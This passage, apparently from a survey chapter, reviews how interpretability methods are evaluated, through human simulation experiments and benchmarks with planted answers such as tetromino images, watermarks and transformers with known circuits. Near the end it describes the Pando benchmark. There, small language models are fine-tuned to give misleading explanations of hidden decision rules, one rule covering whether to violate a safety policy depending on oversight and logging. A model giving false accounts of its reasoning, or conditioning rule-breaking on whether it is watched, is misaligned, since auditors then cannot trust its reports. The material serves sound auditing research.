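*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. The researchers preregistered all four, recording their hypotheses before collecting any data. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. The researchers varied whether the model used all eight features or only two (bathrooms and floor area), and whether participants could see its weights.

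They also showed every group the same predictions. The eight-feature model kept the two-feature model's weights for bathrooms and floor area, and the two models' predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, agreed for nearly all the apartments. So if one group understands its model better, the reason can't be that its model solved an easier problem, as it could be in the botanist's study of flowers.

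In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. If *m* is the model's prediction, *g* the guess at that prediction and *u* the person's own estimate, then

simulation error = |*m* − *g*| and deviation = |*m* − *u*|

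People who could see the two-feature model's weights had by far the lowest simulation error. To predict its output, they needed little more than the two weights, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. People who could see the eight-feature model's weights had the highest simulation error of the four groups, higher than the groups who saw no weights.

Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. On the ten ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to copy it. But people who saw the simple, visible model deviated from it about as much as people who saw the hidden eight-feature model (*p* = 0.5). Those who saw the simple model reported slightly more confidence in it, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but a second experiment did not reproduce this difference.

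The last two apartments tested whether people would notice the model's mistakes. The model overprices apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom. One apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The other, which the experimenters invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model priced it $700,000 above the same apartment with one bathroom. On the invented apartment, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price than people who could not (*p* = 0.003). On the two-bathroom apartment, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they deviated from the model's price. A fifth group, who had no model, gave lower prices for both apartments.

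### Why visible weights made people miss errors

The second experiment, with 750 people, divided the prices by ten to match typical US prices and got much the same results.

The third, with 1,000 people, asked participants to price all twelve apartments before they heard about the model, and then to revise their estimates. The experimenters measured the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves from a first estimate *u₁* to a final estimate *u₂*, relative to the distance from the first estimate to the model's prediction:

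|*u₂* − *u₁*| / |*m* − *u₁*|

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate toward the model's prediction. It is 0.5 for someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and moves to $1 million. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two-feature model with visible weights and the eight-feature model with hidden weights. This time, visible weights did not make people worse at catching the model's mistakes.

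Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons for the change. First, people who price an apartment first have to look at it properly before a table of weights distracts them. Second, they see a different number when they make their final estimate. In the earlier experiments, people saw their own guess at the model's prediction, and those who could see the weights guessed the inflated price more accurately.

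The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model and warned half the participants when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, seeing the model's weights again kept people closer to its inflated prices (*p* < 0.001 for both unusual apartments). With the warning, seeing the weights made no significant difference. Participants in this experiment weren't asked to guess the model's prediction, so anchoring on that guess can't fully explain the effect.

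The researchers favour information overload as the explanation, but "overload" seems a strong word for a display with two weights. A warning to consider the odd layout might remove the difference whatever its cause. The harm appeared in three of the four experiments, so it is better established than the reason for it.

### What a small number of features achieves

Researchers often call a model interpretable because it uses few features. These experiments support part of that claim, since people could predict a model with two visible weights. But a person who simulates a model well also reproduces its mistakes. For example, someone adding $350,000 per bathroom, as the model does, may not notice that a third bathroom is unusual in a one-bedroom apartment.

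The number of features may not matter for other tasks either. In their Airbnb study, Dinu and colleagues varied the number of features shown in each explanation from 1 to 19 and found no evidence that this affected people's ability to pick the more accurate model.

The visible weights did help the experimenters, who noticed the large weight on bathrooms and designed apartments to exploit it. This would have been harder with a black box. A readable model can therefore help people find its flaws even if it hinders those using it to price a series of apartments. The participants were laypeople using a single linear model, and an estate agent might well have noticed the third bathroom without a warning.

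### Working through a model by hand

Both apartment models were linear, so the experiments could not show whether some types of model are easier to simulate than others. Slack, Friedler and colleagues tested this in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They asked 1,000 people to simulate a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden units, and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried.

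Participants saw the tree as a flowchart. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet of multiplications and additions. They then saw the same input with one number changed and predicted the model's new answer. They could look at their earlier calculations but had no worksheet for the new ones. The features had names like "a" and "b", so background knowledge couldn't help. Each possible answer was correct half the time, and the change reversed the model's answer half the time, so guessing would score 50% on each question and get both right 25% of the time.

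| | Original input | Changed input | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Decision trees were clearly the easiest to predict. Logistic regression and the neural network did not differ significantly on the original input, perhaps because their worksheets were so similar. A person can complete a worksheet correctly without understanding the model, so predicting the output for a changed input is a better test. People did this much faster, which suggests that they were not simply recalculating everything. Their score on the neural network was indistinguishable from guessing.

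The datasets were so easy that all three types of model classified the test data perfectly. This helped the comparison, because the models gave nearly the same answers and differed mainly in how they calculated them. People got almost a quarter of the tree questions wrong even though the data had at most five features, and models for real problems are often much larger.

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations needed for each prediction. Each level of a tree takes about three: looking up a value, checking whether the branch ends there, and comparing the value with the cut-off. In their example, one input takes 17 operations over five levels, while another input to the same tree takes 32 over ten. How hard a tree is to simulate can therefore depend on the input.

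People predicted the output of trees less accurately as the number of operations rose. Accuracy showed no clear trend within logistic regression or within neural networks, but people took longer on all three types as the count rose, and some spent over half an hour on a network. People did badly on networks with more than about 100 operations. No other type of model in the study was that large, so the difficulty could come from the size or from something else about networks. The operation count is a plausible measure of how hard a tree is to follow, but nobody can yet use it to compare a tree with a network.

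### Testing people before and after an explanation

With post-hoc explanations, there is a further complication. People may be able to predict a model quite well just from seeing examples of its behaviour. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore measured accuracy both before and after people saw explanations. They tested 32 students who had taken courses in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward test had four steps:

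1. The student studies 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. The student predicts the model's answers on 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. The student studies the original 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. The student predicts the answers on the same new inputs as in step 2.

Students never saw explanations for the test inputs, because some explanations reveal the model's answer. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input and the model's prediction for it, then predicted the model's answer for an altered version. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

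Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. LIME fits a small linear model to the network's behaviour near one input. Anchor gives a rule under which the prediction will almost always stay the same. Prototype uses a specially built network that shows the most similar stored example. Decision Boundary shows edits to the input that would reverse the prediction. Composite combines all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with both tests combined, and the students' average rating of the explanations on a scale from 1 to 7.

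| | Change, reviews | Change, income | Rating, reviews | Rating, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

Before seeing the explanations, students averaged 63% on reviews and 71% on income. Only LIME's gain on income is significant in the table (*p* = 0.014). When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, Prototype improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points (*p* = 0.032), but no method significantly improved forward predictions.

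Two of the 20 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. But the margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of five points. Students also saw the examples and test inputs twice, so practice could account for part of any improvement, but the small changes for most methods suggest that it made little difference.

Students' ratings didn't reliably show which explanations helped. Composite had the second-highest rating on the income data but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. For individual answers, Hase and Bansal estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on income. A modest relationship is still possible, but asking people whether they liked an explanation can't replace a simulation test.

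An explanation can be accurate without helping people predict what the model will do. In one example, the model judged a review that called a film "bittersweet" to be positive, and the explanation method Anchor gave the rule that reviews containing that word are positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary" and changing two other words made the model's answer negative. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help people predict the new answer. Across all the explanation methods, 7 of 13 predictions about the altered review were right.

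### A task people can't do themselves

Most people can tell a positive film review from a negative one, which helps them predict a model that does the same task. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) uses a task where people have almost no such advantage, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are right about 60% of the time, compared with 88% for a linear model that weights individual words and 90% for the language model BERT.

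Participants who saw no explanations predicted the linear model's answers correctly 53.1% of the time. Those who saw its word weights on 20 training reviews were correct 54.5% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. Even after seeing the weights, people could barely predict the answers of a linear model, which is a standard example of an interpretable model.

Arora and colleagues also asked people to edit hotel reviews to make the model less confident in its prediction, without changing the opinion the reviews expressed. With the weights on the screen, people reversed 37% of the linear model's predictions, compared with 8% in the group without explanations. When the weights disappeared for the test, people who had seen them reversed 16%, compared with 15% in the other group. The edits by people who had seen the weights still reduced the model's confidence slightly more,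 by 8.9 points on average compared with 5.9.

LIME and integrated gradients did not help people do this for BERT, but word weights from a linear model that imitated BERT did. People may have learned a few associations, such as that mentions of family make a review look fake, without being able to combine them into a prediction. Testing only whether people could predict the model's output would have missed that partial understanding.

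### Making the test harder one step at a time

The apartment and hotel studies used cases that made prediction harder, but they did not vary the difficulty gradually. Zimmermann and colleagues varied it gradually when they asked people to judge which of two new images would more strongly activate a unit in an image network.

With photographs as the explanation, people scored about 80% on the easy version of the test, in which both new images came from the extremes of the unit's activations on ImageNet. The experimenters then repeated the test with new images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles, but kept the explanatory images at the extremes.

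An image at the 99th percentile is still unusual, since only about 10,000 in a million photographs would activate the unit more strongly. Yet accuracy fell sharply at this first step, and with photographs as the explanation it kept falling at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The 80% figure therefore applies only to a tiny part of the unit's range.

Units that people predicted well in the easy version did not reliably stay predictable when the images were slightly less extreme. A researcher who used the easy test to select well-understood units for a paper might therefore pick many that people understand poorly on those images.

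The harder test may be unfair if a unit responds to dogs at its very highest activations and to something else slightly lower down, because pictures of dogs would then be the wrong explanation for the harder images. Zimmermann and colleagues looked at the activations of 15 units and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of images at the top. This makes such a split less likely but does not rule it out, because two kinds of image can produce overlapping activations. Even if a unit did respond this way, its most extreme images would be a poor explanation of the unit as a whole.

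In the easy version, all nine networks had similar scores, although they differed greatly in size, training data and accuracy. The harder tests included only two of them, so the other seven might differ more on those.

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that running these experiments on all of the roughly 7,000 units in one older network would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced an automated measure that correlates well with the human results. Such agreement isn't guaranteed, because *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) found that metrics computed without people were unstable and did not match the rankings from experiments with people.

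An automated measure can also have the same weaknesses as the test it replaces. If it predicts only how well people do on the most extreme images, a high score, like the 80%, applies only to those images. Auto-interpretability scores, which come from simulation tests with a language model as the participant, have a similar problem with latents for single words.

### When longer rules seem more convincing

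People do not always find short rules more believable than long ones, even though short rules should be easier to apply. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim studied this in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* by showing people pairs of rules and asking which was more plausible. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, and the long rule did so if it had broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores.

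In the main experiment, 258 people made 1,002 judgements. The researchers measured how the length of a rule related to its plausibility with Kendall's *τ*, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. People tended to find longer rules more plausible when the rules were about mushrooms (*τ* = 0.37) or the quality of life in cities (0.20). The correlation was not significant for traffic accidents (0.05) or films (−0.01).

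Part of this preference may come from misunderstanding "and". Every condition in a rule must hold, so each extra condition narrows the rule. But "friends and colleagues" usually means both groups together, and someone who reads a rule that way will think extra conditions widen it. When participants first had to pass questions that checked their understanding of "and", the effect disappeared for cities (−0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28). It is uncertain whether the mushroom result would hold for other mushroom rules, because the researchers used only ten pairs of them and treated every judgement as a separate data point.

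People also paid little attention to how much data supported a rule. In one pair about films, the first rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the second for 29 of 55 (53%). People preferred film rules with higher percentages (*τ* = 0.24), but the number of films behind the percentage had no significant effect. A rule that fits a handful of examples perfectly could therefore seem more convincing than a slightly less accurate rule with far more evidence.

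Experts can also dislike short rules. In an older study that Fürnkranz and colleagues cite, doctors rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred explanations that listed the weight of every attribute. Other studies they cite found that people made more mistakes with larger models. These results are compatible because the first study measured whether people accept a model, while the others measured whether they can use it. For example, people can easily follow a rule that calls a mushroom edible because it smells of anise, but few would eat the mushroom on that basis alone.

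### Removing the advantage of an easy test

People can score well on a simulation test without knowing anything about the model, simply by answering the original question themselves. Suppose that a model with two possible answers is right with probability *a*, a person is right with probability *h*, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the person gives their own answer every time, it will match the model's with probability

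*ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)

For a film-review model with *a* = 0.9 and a person with *h* = 0.95, this is 86%. A researcher who compared 86% with 50% would conclude that the person understood the model very well.

If the model is right on exactly half the test items, *a* is 0.5 and the formula gives 50%, whatever the person knows about films. Hase and Bansal achieved this by including equal numbers of correct positive, incorrect positive, correct negative and incorrect negative predictions. Balancing only the model's positive and negative outputs would stop people from succeeding by always answering "positive", but they could still succeed by judging the reviews themselves. Tests with altered inputs need similar balancing, because if nine out of ten changes leave the model's answer the same, a person who always predicts "no change" scores 90%.

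However, a balanced test contains far more of the model's mistakes than ordinary use does. Hase and Bansal's income-prediction network was right on 83% of its test data, so mistakes made up 17% of ordinary cases but half of the balanced test. Reporting people's scores separately for the model's correct and incorrect predictions would let readers work out the expected score for either mix of cases.

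Even after balancing, people can still learn some things from the examples themselves. To account for this, the experiment needs a group that sees the same inputs and predictions without explanations. A group that sees meaningless explanations, like the random feature weights Dinu and colleagues used, can also show whether something else on the screen is helping.

The remaining choice is which cases to include in the test. In the botanist's example, a person who has seen the original measurements but not the tree, which has its cut-off at 24.5 mm, can predict the tree's answer for a 14 mm or 40 mm petal. At 23 or 26 mm, that person has to guess, while someone who has read the tree knows the answer. The two would score the same on a test made up of typical flowers.

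Cases near a cut-off test whether people know the details of a model, and surprising cases, such as a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, test whether they know where it goes wrong. Researchers should choose both kinds before collecting data and report accuracy at each level of difficulty, so readers can see where people can no longer predict the model.

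## Do explanations find the right answer when it is known in advance?

People can predict a model's output correctly and still be wrong about how the model produces it. For most trained networks, nobody can check whether they are right, because nobody knows the true mechanism. Some researchers therefore build in a known mechanism, called a planted answer. They decide in advance which input features determine the label, or which components of a network carry out a computation, and then check whether an explanation method finds them.

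A test with a planted answer can still be easy. Suppose the botanist invents two species that differ only in petal length and fills 39 other columns with random numbers. Any sensible method will rank petal length first, but so will someone who just computes each column's correlation with the species, without training a model. The test is more informative if that shortcut fails, for example because the species depends on two columns together, or because an irrelevant column shares its measurement errors with the relevant one.

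### Tetris pieces on a noisy background

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built image benchmarks that get harder in both of these ways. Each dataset has 40,000 greyscale images of 64 × 64 pixels. The images contain T-shaped or L-shaped tetrominoes, the four-block pieces from the game Tetris, and a network has to learn which of two classes each image belongs to. In most of the datasets, an image is a weighted sum

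image = *α* × shape + (1 − *α*) × background

where a larger *α* makes the shape easier to see. The right answer is the set of pixels where the shapes are. There are four versions of the task:

- **Linear:** one class has a T near the top left, and the other has an L near the bottom right.
- **Multiplicative:** the shapes are in the same places, but they multiply the background instead of adding to it. If the background is noise that averages zero, the shape changes how much its pixels vary but not their average brightness, so a weighted sum of pixels can't detect it.
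- **Moving shapes:** the T or the L can be anywhere in the image, at any of four rotations.
- **XOR:** both shapes are in every image, and each is either lighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether the two match.

In the XOR task, the class depends on a combination of pixels, as the flowers' species depended on length and width together, so no single pixel is related to the class on its own.

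Each version comes with three backgrounds (independent noise for every pixel, smoothed noise, and real photographs), which makes 12 datasets. The smoothed noise is there to create suppressor variables.

### Features that help a model but predict nothing

A suppressor variable has no relationship with the outcome, but it helps a model by letting it remove noise from another feature. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give a medical example. A blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, who get the disease equally often. In simplified form, with *s* for the disease signal and *d* for the difference between the sexes,

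*x₁* = *s* + *d* (the measured marker)

*x₂* = *d* (the patient's sex)

On its own, *x₂* provides no information about the disease. But *x₁* − *x₂* = *s*, so a linear model with weights of 1 and −1 diagnoses it perfectly. Because the weights are equally large, a doctor who read them might conclude that sex is a risk factor. This can happen even with a two-feature model, which most people would call interpretable by design.

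A remedy for linear models is to score each feature by its covariance with the model's prediction instead of by its weight. The prediction is *s*, so the marker's score is Cov(*s* + *d*, *s*) = Var(*s*), and the score for sex is Cov(*d*, *s*) = 0.

Whether zero is the right score for sex depends on what the explanation is for. The model's prediction changes if *x₂* changes, so an explanation that left sex out would not be faithful to the model. Wilming and colleagues distinguish a feature's influence on the model from its statistical relationship with the outcome, and they use the statistical relationship as their standard because people tend to read a highlighted feature as a fact about the disease. Some of the "false positives" in these benchmarks could therefore be accurate descriptions of the model.

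In the tetromino images with smoothed noise, the suppressors are background pixels near a shape. Neighbouring pixels have similar noise, so a network can use these background pixels to estimate the noise on the shape and subtract it. An explanation that highlights them scores lower. The pixels inside the shapes are defined as correct, which matters for the XOR task because testing each pixel separately for a relationship with the class would reject all of them.

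### Where an edge detector did better

Clark and colleagues tested sixteen explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on up to three kinds of model per task. They compared these with four null models that had no access to the network: two edge-detection filters, a map of random numbers, and the image itself. One of their measures is the share of a map's total importance that falls on the correct pixels. In the linear task, even a uniformly grey map would score at least 12.5% on this measure, because the two shapes' positions cover at least an eighth of the image. A second measure penalises importance just outside a shape less than importance in the far corner.

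Smoothed noise lowered the scores in most cases, as one would expect if the methods highlight suppressors. With smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter, a simple edge detector, beat nearly all sixteen methods on the moving shapes and the XOR task. The networks classified between 99.5% and 100% of these images correctly, so the explanations' failures were not due to the networks failing to learn the task.

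The filter had an advantage with the moving shapes. Clark and colleagues raised *α* until the networks reached at least 80% accuracy, and the moving shapes needed a much higher *α* than the fixed ones (0.375 against 0.02 on smoothed noise). This gave the moving shapes much sharper edges than anything in the background, so Clark and colleagues advise some scepticism about these results. But the explanation methods used the same images and also had access to a nearly perfect network, and most still did worse than the filter.

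Success on the linear task did not reliably predict success on the others. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods designed partly to deal with suppressors, did well on the linear task but worse when the shapes moved. They did best on the XOR task, apparently because they tend to reproduce both shapes, which in that task are always present in the same places. Explanation scores also depended on the kind of network, and could differ greatly between two networks that solved a task about equally well. No method was best overall.

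A later method does better on these benchmarks. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended the covariance remedy to nonlinear models by applying it separately in the neighbourhood of each input. They illustrate the problem with three features,

*x₁* = *s₁* + *d*, *x₂* = *s₂* − *d*, *x₃* = *d*

where the class depends on the sign of *s₁s₂*. The ideal model computes (*x₁* − *x₃*)(*x₂* + *x₃*). Its gradient with respect to the suppressor *x₃* is *s₁* − *s₂*, which is almost never zero, so gradient methods will mark *x₃* as important. The covariance version gives it exactly zero. The method, PatternLocal, consistently outperformed the others on the tetromino images, but it needs representative training data. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned every method's settings on images with known answers, which nobody has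 when explaining a real model.

### A watermark that the model may or may not use

The tetromino results might apply only to artificial images, so Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, planted an answer in photographs of cats and dogs by adding a translucent watermark to 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. They trained some networks on these images, some on images where half of each species had the watermark, and some on images without it. The first group learned to rely on the watermark. Their AUC was 92% on images with the same imbalance but only 79% when the watermark was equally common in both species.

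Five explanation methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups. The researchers measured how much importance each method assigned to the watermarked area compared with the average for the image. Whether the test image had a watermark explained over 45% of the variation in this measure, while how the network was trained explained at most 3%. An earlier, well-known demonstration credited one of these methods with discovering that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. The classifier may well have relied on the watermark, but the method would probably have highlighted it even if the classifier had not.

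The maps may still contain information about the network, for two reasons. First, networks trained without watermarks did worse on the imbalanced images than on clean ones (85% against 90%), so the watermark affected their answers and a faithful map could mark it. Second, the researchers discarded the sign of each pixel's importance, and the signs changed fastest when Adebayo and colleagues randomised networks. But anyone who looks only at the bright areas of such a map can't tell which network relies on the watermark.

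### Transformers with known circuits

To test claims about circuits, researchers need networks whose internal computation they know. A program called Tracr translates a short algorithm into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. But most of the resulting weights are zero, so a method that works on such a network might not work on an ordinary one.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, instead trained 86 small transformers to follow known algorithms. Of these, 85 came from Tracr programs. The other performs indirect object identification, which means completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The researchers assign each step of the algorithm to a component of the network, and training then combines three penalties:

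1. They run the algorithm on one input but replace the result of one step with its value from a second input. They make the same swap in the component assigned to that step, and penalise the network if its output differs from the algorithm's.
2. They swap the activations of a component that has no assigned step, and penalise the network if its answer changes.
3. They penalise wrong answers when nothing has been swapped.

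Gupta and colleagues found that with an earlier training method, which lacked the second penalty, components outside the intended circuit still affected the output, so the answer key would have been wrong. With the penalty, the 16 networks they used for their main tests passed every check of the first two kinds on held-out data.

They then ran five circuit-finding methods on these 16 networks and measured how well each ranked the connections inside the circuit above those outside it. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than three of the others. It was not significantly different from EAP-IG, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients at several points between two inputs. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that the two are equally good, but 16 networks are too few to show that. In an earlier comparison, which used circuits that people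 had worked out by hand, ACDC and a method called Subnetwork Probing performed about equally well. With known circuits, ACDC did clearly better than Subnetwork Probing (*p* ≈ 0.0004).

The ranking may partly reflect how the researchers planted the circuits. They trained the networks until they made no errors on the checks. This left very small gradients, which the researchers suggest could explain why two of the gradient-based methods did badly. The answer key is also imperfect, because some components outside the circuits affected the output when the researchers set components to zero instead of swapping in values from other inputs.

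### Faithful circuits and correct circuits

The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (MIB), by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), is larger and mostly uses ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. Its tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions.

The first part of the benchmark scores circuits. Let *m* be the difference between the model's scores for two competing answers. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a network *N* is

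*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

where *m*(∅) is the value with every component replaced. If *m* is 0 for the empty circuit, 4 for the full network and 3 for the circuit, then *f* = 0.75. A large enough circuit will always be faithful, so Mueller and colleagues measure *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. Their main score is the average distance between *f* and 1, so lower is better.

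EAP-IG did best overall. On indirect object identification, it scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on the four language models (lower is better), while random circuits scored about 0.7. On the harder science questions, it scored 0.22 on Llama. The methods therefore look particularly good on indirect object identification, which is also the best-studied task in the field.

These scores show that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, but nobody knows the true circuits in these models. Mueller and colleagues therefore included one network with a planted circuit, and the ranking there is quite different:

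| Method | Distance from faithfulness, GPT-2 (lower is better) | AUC for planted connections (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Intervening on each connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.71 |

Both columns are for indirect object identification. Intervening on each connection separately gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 but ranked the planted connections worse than random numbers did. Information flow routes, which compare activations without intervening, gave much less faithful circuits but ranked the planted connections as well as EAP-IG did. The columns come from different networks, and one planted circuit is very little evidence. Intervening on each connection is also slow, so that method was run on fewer examples. Still, a high faithfulness score is clearly no substitute for testing a method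 against a known answer.

The second part tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. In adding 17 and 25, for example, a model might store the fact that it has to carry a one. If researchers replace that variable with its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is how often the model's output changes as predicted. These are averages across layers, in per cent:

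| What the researchers replace | Position of the correct choice (Gemma 2) | Carried digit (Llama 3.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Directions found by distributed alignment search | 77 | 54 |
| Selected SAE latents | 51 | 38 |
| Selected individual activations | 63 | 47 |
| The whole activation vector | 44 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search learns its directions from the hypothesis it is testing, so we would expect it to do best. Comparing SAE latents with individual untransformed activations is fairer, because the same procedure selects both. Across the tasks, the latents did no better. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team in a follow-up competition made significant gains on this part of the benchmark using low-dimensional and nonlinear projections.

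The low scores for the carried digit are hard to interpret because the methods may have missed the variable, or Llama may add numbers without using one. Mueller and colleagues mention both possibilities, and only a planted variable could distinguish between them.

### Language models with hidden rules

The benchmarks so far test whether a method finds a mechanism. An auditor who suspects a model has a hidden rule needs to know whether the method helps more than questioning the model would. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to measure this.

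They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to answer yes or no according to a randomly generated decision tree. Every input describes a case with ten named fields. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and the fields include the level of oversight, whether logging is on, and the estimated risk. The other scenarios are about buying a car and choosing a film. Each tree uses between one and four of the ten fields. The researchers also trained the models to explain themselves in one of three ways:

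- **Faithful:** the model gives its answer and then the true reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off".
- **Misleading:** the model gives a confident reason based on a different rule, which uses none of the same fields.
- **None:** the model learns only to answer yes or no.

There are 20 models for each combination of scenario, tree depth and type of explanation, 720 in total. Each followed its rule on more than 95% of held-out cases.

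The evaluation then goes as follows:

1. The researchers show GPT-5.1 ten random cases with the model's answers.
2. In most conditions they add one more source of information about the same ten cases, such as the output of an interpretability tool.
3. GPT-5.1 writes down what it thinks the rule is.
4. GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 new cases, and the score is how often it matches the model.

The added source can be the model's own explanation, which the researchers get by starting its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because". The table shows accuracy for each type of training, in per cent and averaged over scenarios and depths, with margins of error of about 2 points.

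| Information besides the ten answers | No explanations | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model explains itself faithfully, asking it for explanations works best. Gradients and relevance patching, a related method, also beat the ten answers alone in that case. They work best when the explanations are unfaithful, improving on the ten answers by roughly 3 to 5 points. SAE latents and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any of the three conditions.

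If the benchmark had used only the easiest or only the hardest rules, the tools would have seemed barely different. Among models without explanations, ten answers alone gave 94.4% accuracy on rules with one field, which left little room for a tool to help. On rules with two fields, relevance patching raised accuracy from 83.9% to 90.4%. On rules with four fields, every method scored between 57% and 61%. Always guessing the more common answer could score up to 60% because up to 60% of a tree's labels could be the same.

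Accuracy also doesn't fully measure what the tools found, because GPT-5.1 needs both the right fields and the right thresholds to predict the answers, and the thresholds are hard to infer from ten cases. Zhong and colleagues therefore scored the fields separately with F1, which penalises both missing fields and wrongly named ones. On the four-field rules, relevance patching scored 56.7%, compared with 34.0% for the ten answers alone.

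### The elicitation confounder

Zhong and colleagues varied the explanations because of a problem they call the elicitation confounder. Suppose an auditor uses an SAE to discover that a model refuses loans to people under 25. If the auditor could have learned this by asking the model, the discovery doesn't show that looking inside was necessary. Many evaluations of interpretability tools don't control for this.

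They express the idea as a limit on what a tool can add. Let *D* be the ten cases and answers, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's answer to it. The most that *W* can add to the accuracy of the best possible predictor is

gain ≤ √( ½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) )

The term *I*, the conditional mutual information, measures how much *W* reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has everything else. If the model has fully explained its rule, no uncertainty remains, so *I* is zero and even a perfect tool adds nothing. When *I* is above zero, the limit is loose, since a gain of 5 points requires only about 0.007 bits. A tool can also supply plenty of information that an auditor fails to use.

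The limit applies to an ideal predictor, which GPT-5.1 is not. A tool could therefore raise GPT-5.1's score by helping it use information already in the ten answers, without adding any. One baseline, a program that doesn't examine the model's internals, suggests that this matters. It generates many decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten answers, and predicts each new case by a vote among them. It scored 77.1% on models without explanations and 78.5% on those with misleading ones, only 0.2 points below relevance patching in the second case. The program has the advantage of assuming that the rule is a decision tree, but an auditor with a good guess about the form of a rule might do nearly as well without any tool.

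Relevance patching does seem to provide information about the rule, since it identified the fields better than the voting program did (78.4% against 68.0% on models without explanations). Zhong and colleagues also examined the tools' raw scores for individual fields. Whether a field was in the planted rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores, but 2% of the variation in scores from the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activations into words. The logit lens gave some fields high scores whether or not the model used them, and which field was being scored explained 47% of the variation.

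The researchers also had an AI agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours trying to improve on these results. It tried 78 variants, including ones based on SAEs and attention weights. The best was only one or two points more accurate than relevance patching.

### Do the scores for autoencoders measure quality?

A benchmark can be flawed even if its tasks are sensible. Researchers use SAEBench, the standard set of measures for sparse autoencoders, to decide which new designs are better. In May 2026 Chanin tested the measures themselves in three ways.

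The simplest check was to score the same SAE five times with different random seeds. Any change in the score must be noise, and Chanin used the size of that noise to calculate how far apart two SAEs' scores have to be for a single run of each to show a real difference.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
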